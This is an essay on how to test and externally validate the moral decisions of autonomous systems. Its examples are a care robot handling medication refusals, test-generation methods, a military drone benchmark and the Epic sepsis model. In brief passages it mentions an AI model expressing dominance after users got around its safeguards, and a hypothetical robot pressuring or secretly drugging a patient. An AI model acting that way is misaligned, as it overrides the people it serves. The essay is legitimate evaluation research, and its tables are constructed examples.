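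Suppose the car blocks the ambulance when it could let it through only by scraping another car. Blocking is then 0.5 worse than the best action, so the car fails if the tolerance is below 0.5. If the car could let the ambulance through only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking would be the best action and the car would pass. With a tolerance of 0.6, the car would pass in both situations, so somebody has to justify the tolerance as well as the three scores.

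A program then searches for informative situations. It can repeatedly alter a scenario to bring the car closer to a violation or to a tie between two actions. Stakeholders review a selection of passes and failures and object to any mark they think is wrong, and the program adjusts the test model to fit their objections. The process ends when nobody objects to the marking, even if the car fails. Akintunde and colleagues present this as an initial proposal and report no results. If the stakeholders were the car's developers, they could easily adjust the standard to suit the car.

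In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for test scenarios and ran it on simulated power grids, fire-rescue drones and traffic routes. One statistical model predicts the measurable outcomes of a scenario, such as fire damage. Another, trained on choices between pairs, predicts which outcomes a stakeholder would prefer. The program picks the next scenario partly for how much it would improve both models, which reduces the number of computationally demanding simulations needed. Compared with other methods, it produced up to twice as many of the target test cases and covered large spaces of scenarios 1.25 times as well.

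The search also favours scenarios with outcomes the stakeholder is predicted to like. A tester looking for failures would presumably have to reverse that preference. In the experiments, GPT-4o played the stakeholder, following a written description of what to value. Parashar and colleagues also assume that the possible scenarios and the full list of outcomes to measure are known in advance, so a search that measures only fire damage and cost would miss a drone filming people in their bedrooms.

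Metamorphic testing extends the consistency check by having the tester specify how the answers to two related cases should compare, even when they should differ. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the driving program that comes with a commercial simulator. One rule was that changing a pedestrian's age or sex should not change what the car does. Another was that the car should be less likely to hit a person than an animal.

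The simulated car started at a high speed, such as 100 km/h, so that it couldn't avoid a collision. With a woman straight ahead and a girl in the left lane, it tended to spare the woman and hit the girl. With a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, it hit the pedestrian. These results are good reasons to investigate the program, but they don't show that it values boars more than people. It may have failed to recognise either of them, or it may always steer the same way in an emergency. Running the case again with the two positions swapped would help to tell which explanation is right.

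### Covering combinations

Evaluators can search for situations that seem likely to expose failures. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) quotes an engineer who prefers to put most of the effort into worst-case scenarios, because covering every possible case would be too expensive. Combinatorial testing instead uses as few tests as possible to cover every combination of a few circumstances.

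Evaluators can choose test dilemmas using a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and each column is a factor. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) defines a covering array of strength *t* as one in which any *t* columns contain every combination of their values at least once. Four factors with three values each give 81 possible tests, but nine are enough to cover every pair of values from different factors.

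Six factors with three values each give 3⁶ = 729 possible tests. There are 15 ways to choose two factors, and each has nine combinations of values, so a test set has to include 135 pairs of values. The 12 constructed refusals below include all of them.

| Test | Harm of missing the dose | Patient's mind | Her reason | Refusals in a row | Who answers the phone | Who can overhear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
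| 1 | slight | clear | dizziness | 3 | nurse | nobody |
| 2 | slight | sometimes confused | none | 3 | doctor | daughter |
| 3 | moderate | clear | none | 1 | nurse | daughter |
| 4 | moderate | sometimes confused | tired of pills | 10 | doctor | nobody |
| 5 | moderate | delirious | dizziness | 1 | doctor | neighbour |
| 6 | serious | sometimes confused | dizziness | 1 | nobody | nobody |
| 7 | serious | delirious | none | 10 | nurse | neighbour |
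| 8 | serious | clear | tired of pills | 3 | nobody | neighbour |
| 9 | slight | delirious | tired of pills | 10 | nobody | daughter |
| 10 | slight | sometimes confused | tired of pills | 1 | nurse | neighbour |
| 11 | moderate | delirious | none | 3 | nobody | nobody |
| 12 | serious | clear | dizziness | 10 | doctor | daughter |

The US standards institute NIST notes that the size of the smallest possible table is generally unknown, except in one special case. Twelve tests are enough here, though fewer might also work.

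Testing every pair of values is often enough for ordinary software. Moura's *Combinatorial Testing and Covering Arrays* reproduces a finding that pair testing could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 cases, and that only three devices needed tests of larger combinations. Moral decisions may well depend on combinations of more than two features. A patient's refusal of a heart drug, for example, means something different when the patient is clear-headed and refusing for the first time. That combination of three values is missing from the table, although it describes the heart-drug case that the robot's author started with.

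Twelve tests can cover at most 12 of the 27 combinations of values for any three factors. According to SigmaZone's *covering arrays*, a software vendor's help page, five factors with three values each need 11 tests to cover every pair of values and 37 to cover every triple. The table also covers only the factors in its headings, so adding rows would not have brought in eavesdroppers if the evaluators hadn't thought of them.

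Kilov and colleagues similarly spread their 1,000 cases across different moral concerns. They crossed 50 combinations of concerns, such as harm and loyalty, with four areas of life, and took five cases from nearly every one of the 200 resulting cells. This prevents a test from being mostly about harm, though the list of concerns comes from a psychological theory that other psychologists dispute.

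### REBAR and the bystanders

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) generated tests for a military use. Their benchmark, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, scored a simulated drone that searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar. They divided five broad principles, including reliability and equity, into 135 things that a simulator can measure, such as whether the drone recognises a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

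They ran the drone in 215 configurations, varying its direction of approach, the amount of concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The values they list for these four factors allow only 72 combinations (4 × 2 × 3 × 3), and they don't explain how the remaining configurations differed. The configurations fell into 12 levels of what they call ethical difficulty.

Much of this difficulty comes from perception. In the examples, finding an object in an open field on a clear day scores lowest on a five-point scale, and finding one in a cluttered place in the rain scores highest. Rain makes a civilian harder for the drone to detect without making it harder to decide what the drone should do about her.

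Each run produces a score, based on the difficulty of the measurements the drone passed, and a confidence value, which is the share of measurements it passed. In a worked example, the drone passes three measurements with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so its score is the lowest of these, 30, with 100% confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest measurement, which raises its score to 50 but lowers its confidence to about 67%. An evaluator who compared only the scores would rank the second run higher, despite the failure.

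The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. It was also supposed to avoid marking targets when bystanders were close, but its confidence on this task was low even in the easy configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that it shouldn't operate where civilians are likely to be present.

This result is valuable because a test of whether the drone found its targets would have missed it. It is unsurprising, though, because the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target all concern how certain the drone's detections are, and none concerns who is standing nearby. The test exposed the omission because it included more of the things that matter than the drone's program did. It covered only one simple program on one kind of mission, so we don't know how well the benchmark would distinguish between drones that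 do take bystanders into account.

### Don't outside authors have moral assumptions too?

Automating a test doesn't remove its designers' moral judgments. Under one of the rules that Tang and colleagues wrote for cars, a pedestrian who is breaking traffic rules should be more likely to be hit in an unavoidable accident than one who is obeying them. They describe their principles as widely recognised common sense, and for this one they cite a survey in which 86% of respondents chose to hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. The girl was also straight ahead, so some respondents may simply have preferred not to swerve. Many people would deny that a child should be at greater risk because she misread a traffic light, and a car designed to follow their view would fail the test.

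An outside author's assumptions are still less of a problem than the developer's, because they are less likely to match the framework's. They may favour the robot in one case and count against it in the next. Having several authors helps further, especially if their backgrounds lead them to see a refusal differently. A pharmacist, a night nurse and a patient who has stopped taking a drug against advice will probably notice different things.

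Evaluators should also report where the panel disagreed, not just the majority's answer. If three of five members would call the doctor after a third refusal and two wouldn't, a robot that doesn't call has sided with the minority rather than made a mistake. Reporting the split lets readers who share the minority's view score the case for themselves.

None of this helps with assumptions that everyone on the panel shares. Five people who volunteer to test a care robot may all assume that a robot should watch the patient take her pills, an assumption the patient may not share.

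### A test plan for the care robot

In this hypothetical plan, the hospital uses the claim about adults who refuse tablets in private flats. Its panel has two patients, a nurse, a pharmacist and an ethicist, none of whom works for the developer. The panelists record their answers separately before the test. The developer gets 100 practice cases, and the hospital seals another 500.

| Kind of case | Example | Cases | The robot fails if |
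|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | She has chest pain as she refuses | 40 | it gets any case wrong |
| Contested | She has considered refusing for months | 20 | it ever does something that no panel member accepts |
| Pairs | Private inbox or reception screen | 60 (30 pairs) | it gets more than one pair wrong |
| Ask, wait or hand over | She may have taken a tablet already | 40 | it gets more than two wrong |
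| Outside its vocabulary | She refuses because she is fasting | 28 | it carries on as usual in more than two |
| Ordinary | She wants to finish her tea | 300 | it calls the doctor in any case |
| Combinations | The 12 refusals in the earlier table | 12 | it ever does something that no panel member accepts |

The 300 ordinary cases are a random sample from the logs, each from a different patient. If the robot makes no needless calls in them, the hospital can be fairly confident that it would make them on fewer than 1% of ordinary evenings, provided the patients in its trial behave like those in the logs. The hospital uses judgement to set the other thresholds, based on how much damage a mistake would do. It reports each row separately because a robot that failed all 28 of the cases outside its vocabulary could still respond acceptably in the other 472, for an overall score of 94%.

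The hospital can predict some of the results without running a simulation. The robot can only call the doctor or accept the refusal, so it will fail every case where it should ask a question. It also encodes the private inbox and the reception screen as the same two numbers, so it can't pass that pair of cases.

The developer could add the missing actions and a variable for privacy, then have the robot tested on new cases. Or she and the hospital could agree on a smaller claim, that the robot chooses acceptably between calling the doctor and accepting the refusal once a nurse has confirmed that the patient is refusing, checked the facts, and rated harm and autonomy. The robot might well pass a test of that claim, but the nurse would be making most of the judgments.

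## What would external validation of machine ethics require?

A robot that passes the hospital's sealed test has only responded to written cases, so the hospital doesn't yet know how it will do in patients' flats. Medical researchers have the same problem with formulas that predict illness. They address it through external validation, in which independent researchers test a formula on patients its developers never studied. For a moral decision framework, external validation would mean that independent people test it on cases the developers didn't choose, in or near the setting where it will be used.

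### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find it hard to recognize sepsis as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported that the model's area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that this is the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

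*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of only 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors gave antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the 843 cases anyway, so the model could have improved on ordinary care in only 7% of sepsis cases.

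The two sets of figures differ largely because they are based on different standards of correctness. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

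A later study of the same model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays and found an area of 0.62. Excluding predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis lowered the area to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's data probably encode doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, which then appear in the records the model uses.

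Results also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the model and found an average of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time external testing supported the developer's figures. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis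 cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Five requirements

The sepsis studies suggest what an external validation of a moral framework would need:

1. a claim with stated limits
2. independent evaluators who have access to the system
3. measures that the framework's developers didn't define
4. a comparison with what people do now
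5. a new test after each update

The hospital has already limited its claim to adults who refuse tablets in private flats. It should also say which version of the robot the claim covers and how many cases the claim leaves out. The second sepsis model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the result describes only the other 70%. Similarly, if the hospital's claim covers only refusals that a nurse has confirmed, evaluators should report how many refusals no nurse saw.

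Independent evaluators can do little without access to information about the system. The Michigan researchers could check the first sepsis model because their hospital used it and had its scores. Outsiders may not have that access. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) mention in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that full details of how Epic developed the second version are available to its customers. The care robot's evaluators would need its logs, including what it sensed and which actions it considered, because its final choices alone wouldn't show whether it had respected a refusal or failed to detect it. They would also need the right to publish a bad result.

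The choice of measure can change the result even when the system's output stays the same. Dutta and colleagues marked the same scores from the second sepsis model against three established definitions of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A moral framework will probably be at least as sensitive to the choice, so evaluators should use several measures:

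- *Harms*, such as falls or hospital admissions after missed doses, are fairly easy to count, but a patient can fall ill after a decision that was right.
- *Complaints* can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. They underrepresent patients who are too confused or too dependent on their carers to complain.
- *The judgements of the people affected* show whether patients felt that the robot had listened to them. A patient may be satisfied with a robot that quietly gave way on a drug she needed.
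- *Blind expert review* means that nurses or ethicists read accounts of real evenings without knowing whether a person or the robot made the decision. Someone has to rewrite the accounts first, because a robot's log doesn't read like a nurse's note.

Any disagreement between these measures is worth reporting. For example, if hospital admissions fall after the robot arrives but complaints about bullying rise, the robot may be preventing harm by pressuring patients until they give in. Averaging the two measures would hide this.

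The comparison with human practice can make a system look better or worse. Suppose nurses mishandle 60 refusals in 1,000 and the robot mishandles 50. The robot's 5% error rate is an improvement on the nurses' 6%. But if 20 of the robot's mistakes left a confused patient without help, and only 5 of the nurses' did, the hospital could reasonably keep the nurses. Evaluators should also check whether the robot adds anything. If it calls the doctor mainly when a nurse has already written "worried about her" in the notes, it may be repeating the nurse's judgement, as the first sepsis model seems to have repeated the doctors'.

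After an update, evaluators have to repeat at least some of this work, and with an explicit formula they can work out how much. If the robot's developer raises the weight on harm from 2 to 2.5, the robot's choice changes only when the autonomy score is between 2 and 2.5 times the harm score. Evaluators can recalculate every past case and review only the ones where the choice changed. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model, because an update meant to improve its tone could affect any of its decisions. Dennis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record the versions of such systems and measure how they drift over time.

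### From old records to live use

Medicine usually approaches live use in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart drugs, lists six stages, from development on past records to surveillance after release. A moral framework could go through a shorter sequence of replay, silent running, a supervised pilot and monitored use.

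In a replay, evaluators present refusals from old records to the robot and see what it would have done. This takes few resources and can't hurt anyone, but the records show only what followed the nurse's choice. Suppose the robot agrees with the nurse in 270 of 300 refusals. The other 30 matter most for comparing the robot with the nurse, but nobody knows what would have happened in them if the robot had decided.

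Off-policy evaluation, a set of methods that *AI as an intervention* recommends for medical AI, can sometimes help. Roughly, evaluators look for similar refusals in which a nurse did what the robot would have done, and see how those turned out. This works only if nurses sometimes made different choices in similar cases and the records include whatever influenced those choices. A nurse who called the doctor because the patient sounded frightened may not have written that down.

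The next stage is silent running, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing a system on new cases in its intended setting without affecting patients' care. Dutta and colleagues tested the second sepsis model this way across nine hospitals, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. A care robot tested this way would record what it would do about each refusal while a nurse made the decision. If the robot used a language model, real patients and records would also give it fewer signs that it was being tested than a scripted case would.

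Keeping the output hidden prevents it from influencing the outcomes it is tested against. Wong and colleagues tested the second sepsis model while doctors were seeing its alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis, the alert could help produce the evidence that it was correct. They found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after hospitals adopted the model, which is somewhat reassuring. A care robot's decision to call the doctor could likewise appear correct if the call itself led the doctor to record the refusal as serious.

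*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can't directly establish whether a system saves staff time. Silent running also can't show how a patient responds when a machine, rather than a nurse, asks her to reconsider. And because the nurse makes every decision, the robot never faces the consequences of its own, so it still meets a calm patient on Tuesday even if its choice on Monday would have upset her.

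Keeping the robot silent also raises an ethical problem. If it detects an emergency that the nurse has missed, somebody should find out in time to act. The hospital could appoint a person outside the trial to see only those warnings. Practice here isn't settled. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials vary hugely and lack clear guidelines.

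In a supervised pilot, the robot acts and a nurse can stop it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early live studies that covers clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Human factors matter a lot here because a nurse who has approved fifty sensible choices may approve the next one without reading it. Evaluators also need to record what the robot proposed before the nurse intervened, because otherwise her corrections will count as the robot's successes.

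If the pilot goes well, the hospital could randomly assign some homes to the robot and others to ordinary care, then compare the results. The next stage is monitored use, in which evaluators keep reviewing a random sample of evenings and all complaints. The hospital should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the robot, because withdrawing it will be harder once staff depend on it.

Medicine has described the standard that machine ethics would be copying, but often skips the later stages itself. HealthDay (2026) reports that only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials.

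### Testing the simulation itself

Field data can also show how far to trust a simulation. Before the pilot, the robot's developers use their simulation to predict how often it will fail in each kind of situation, and leave the predictions with the hospital. Evaluators then mark the robot's conduct in the field without seeing those predictions. Here is a constructed example:

| Situation | Predicted failure rate | Cases in the field | Expected failures | Observed failures |
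|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is only delaying | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 24 |
| Clear refusal, facts known | 4% | 300 | 12 | 10 |
| Refusal with uncertain facts | 10% | 150 | 15 | 41 |
| Emergency | 0.5% | 40 | 0.2 | 0 |

Chance could easily explain the differences between the predicted and observed rates for delays and clear refusals. When facts were uncertain, the robot failed in 27% of cases, nearly three times the predicted rate. The simulation probably makes it too easy for the robot to find things out. Developers can still use it to compare designs for clear refusals, but they shouldn't rely on its predictions where the robot has to establish the facts.

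The emergency row contains almost no information, even though it shows no failures in 40 cases. If the true failure rate were 5%, ten times the prediction, there would still be a 13% chance of that result.

Each situation needs its own prediction. If the robot had failed much less often than predicted during delays, the total number of failures might have matched the forecast even though the simulation was wrong about both delays and uncertain facts. After developers adjust the simulation to fit these results, they need new predictions and new field cases to test it again, for the same reason that a framework's author can't count the cases she used to set its weights as evidence for it.

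### How much field data would it take?

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that the robot mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 serious refusals. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs to observe about 3,000 serious refusals without a failure. If a serious refusal arises once in every 1,000 hours of use, that takes three million hours, or about 342 years for one robot working day and night. A thousand robots could reach that total in about four months.

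Those figures assume that everything goes well. If the robot fails once, the requirement rises to about 4,700 refusals. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, a record with no observed failures has to be twice as long, at 6,000 refusals. If the developer replaces the software every three months and the old evidence no longer applies, about 1,370 robots would have to run continuously to finish the test before the next replacement.

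The same arithmetic once made self-driving cars look impossible to validate. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the human rate. GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

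Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had logged about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to the 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give a clearer result. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

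Independent figures show a smaller effect in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of the miles, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found that the taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in one of them, Austin. The taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results don't extend to unmapped rural roads.

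Kalra and Paddock argued that developers couldn't drive such distances before releasing their cars. Waymo's record doesn't refute this, because most of the evidence came from a service that was already operating. The record also covers several years, during which the software presumably changed, so it is better evidence about the company's cars in general than about the current version.

A care robot's developers could collect evidence the same way, starting small and expanding as the record grows, but failures would be harder to count. Police and insurers record crashes, and almost everyone agrees on what a crash is, but nobody files a report when a robot talks a patient out of a reasonable refusal.

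### What do we know about moral conduct in the field?

Researchers have put care robots in people's homes, but very little of the existing field research measures moral decisions. In trials of a household robot called Hobbit, for example, 16 older adults lived with it for several weeks, and the researchers studied how safe, usable and acceptable they found it. These things are necessary to know, but a patient may find a robot safe and easy to use without ever learning that it failed to call her doctor when it should have.

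Language models already have many real users, so researchers can observe them on a much larger scale. In its 2025 study *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic analysed 700,000 anonymised conversations between users and its model Claude. It kept about 308,000 in which the answer called for some judgement rather than plain facts, and used a language model to label the values expressed in Claude's replies. This produced a list of more than 3,000 values in five broad groups. Practical values were the largest group, at roughly a third, and professionalism and clarity were among the most common individual values. A few conversations showed values that Anthropic had tried to train out, such as dominance, probably because users had found ways around the model's safeguards.

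The study has a big advantage over scripted dilemmas because users brought their own problems, which nobody had selected to suit the model. It also found something a developer would want to fix. But it didn't follow up on what happened to users, and a reply can express care for a user and still give her bad advice. Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own model as the judge. An outside team with access to the same conversations could have people grade some of them blind, and later ask users whether the advice had served them well.

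### What do standards, laws and audits check?

Several kinds of outside check exist or are being developed, but meeting the IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001 standards would not validate a robot's moral decisions. Complying with IEEE 7000 shows only how a team worked. IEEE 7001 covers transparency, including whether a user can ask a robot why it did something. A robot could meet both standards and still make a bad decision, even if it explained that decision clearly.

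An ethics assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is ethically acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each step, comes closer. Its main benefit is that the developer has to write down the premises that a case-study simulation leaves unstated, such as the assumption that the test cases represent real refusals. Reviewers can then see where evidence is missing. But the argument is only as good as its evidence. If the only evidence for "the robot respects autonomy" is twelve scripted dilemmas, including them in an assurance case won't make that evidence stronger.

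The European Union's AI Act allows developers to test some high-risk systems in the real world before selling them, under a plan that the authorities approve and generally with the participants' informed consent. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After release, providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. These rules protect participants and expose serious failures, but they leave the monitoring to the provider and don't set a standard for how well a robot should handle an ordinary refusal.

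AI developers also moved towards outside audits in 2026. An auditor who checks a company's internal controls can find out whether it ran the tests it promised, fixed the problems it found and reported its incidents honestly. This would be useful because outsiders usually can't tell how many failed runs preceded a published success. But a company can follow its procedures perfectly even if its tests are weak. To validate a moral framework externally, auditors would have to choose cases and examine the system's decisions themselves.

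### Objections to field validation

One objection is that field trials expose people to the harms they are meant to measure. The stages reduce this risk, because the robot handles real cases silently before it can affect anyone, and after that a nurse can stop it. Skipping the trials also exposes people to harm, usually more of them, and nobody records it. Hundreds of hospitals used the first sepsis model before outsiders showed how many cases it missed. The objection is much stronger when patients can't consent. People with dementia may be unable to agree to a trial, but if the hospital excludes them, it will have no evidence about the patients whose refusals are hardest to interpret. The hospital could run the robot silently for longer with these patients, with permission from whoever makes decisions for them, or keep it away from them.

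Some dilemmas are too rare for any trial to collect enough of them. If a robot has to choose between two endangered patients once every ten million hours, observing 3,000 such choices would take 30 billion hours. Evaluators can collect near misses, which are more common, and check whether the robot recognises the beginning of such a situation and gets help. They can also run severe tests in simulation, but a simulation that predicts ordinary refusals well may still be wrong about emergencies, because its predictions about them were never checked against field data. The sensible response is to leave these choices out of the validation claim and design the robot to hand them to a person when there is time. There may not be time, so the hospital has to decide whether to use the robot knowing that this part of its conduct is untested.

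The most basic objection is that outcomes can't settle what is right. Suppose a competent patient refuses her heart drug, the robot respects her decision, and she dies a month later. Her death doesn't show that the robot was wrong. If the robot had secretly put the drug in her tea and she had lived, her survival wouldn't show that it was right to do so. Field data therefore can't show whether a framework that puts more weight on harm is better than one that puts more on autonomy.

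However, moral frameworks also depend on factual claims, which field data can refute. The care robot calls the doctor because its formula predicts that the call will prevent 4 units of harm. If doctors almost never change anything after such calls, the prediction is false and the robot is overriding patients without benefit, which is a mistake under either framework. Field data could also refute a claim that patients don't mind the calls. The people affected may also raise considerations that the framework leaves out. For example, a patient might object that a message about her heart appeared on the screen at reception. Evaluators would still have to argue about how much these considerations matter, but they could base their arguments on the robot's actual effects on people.
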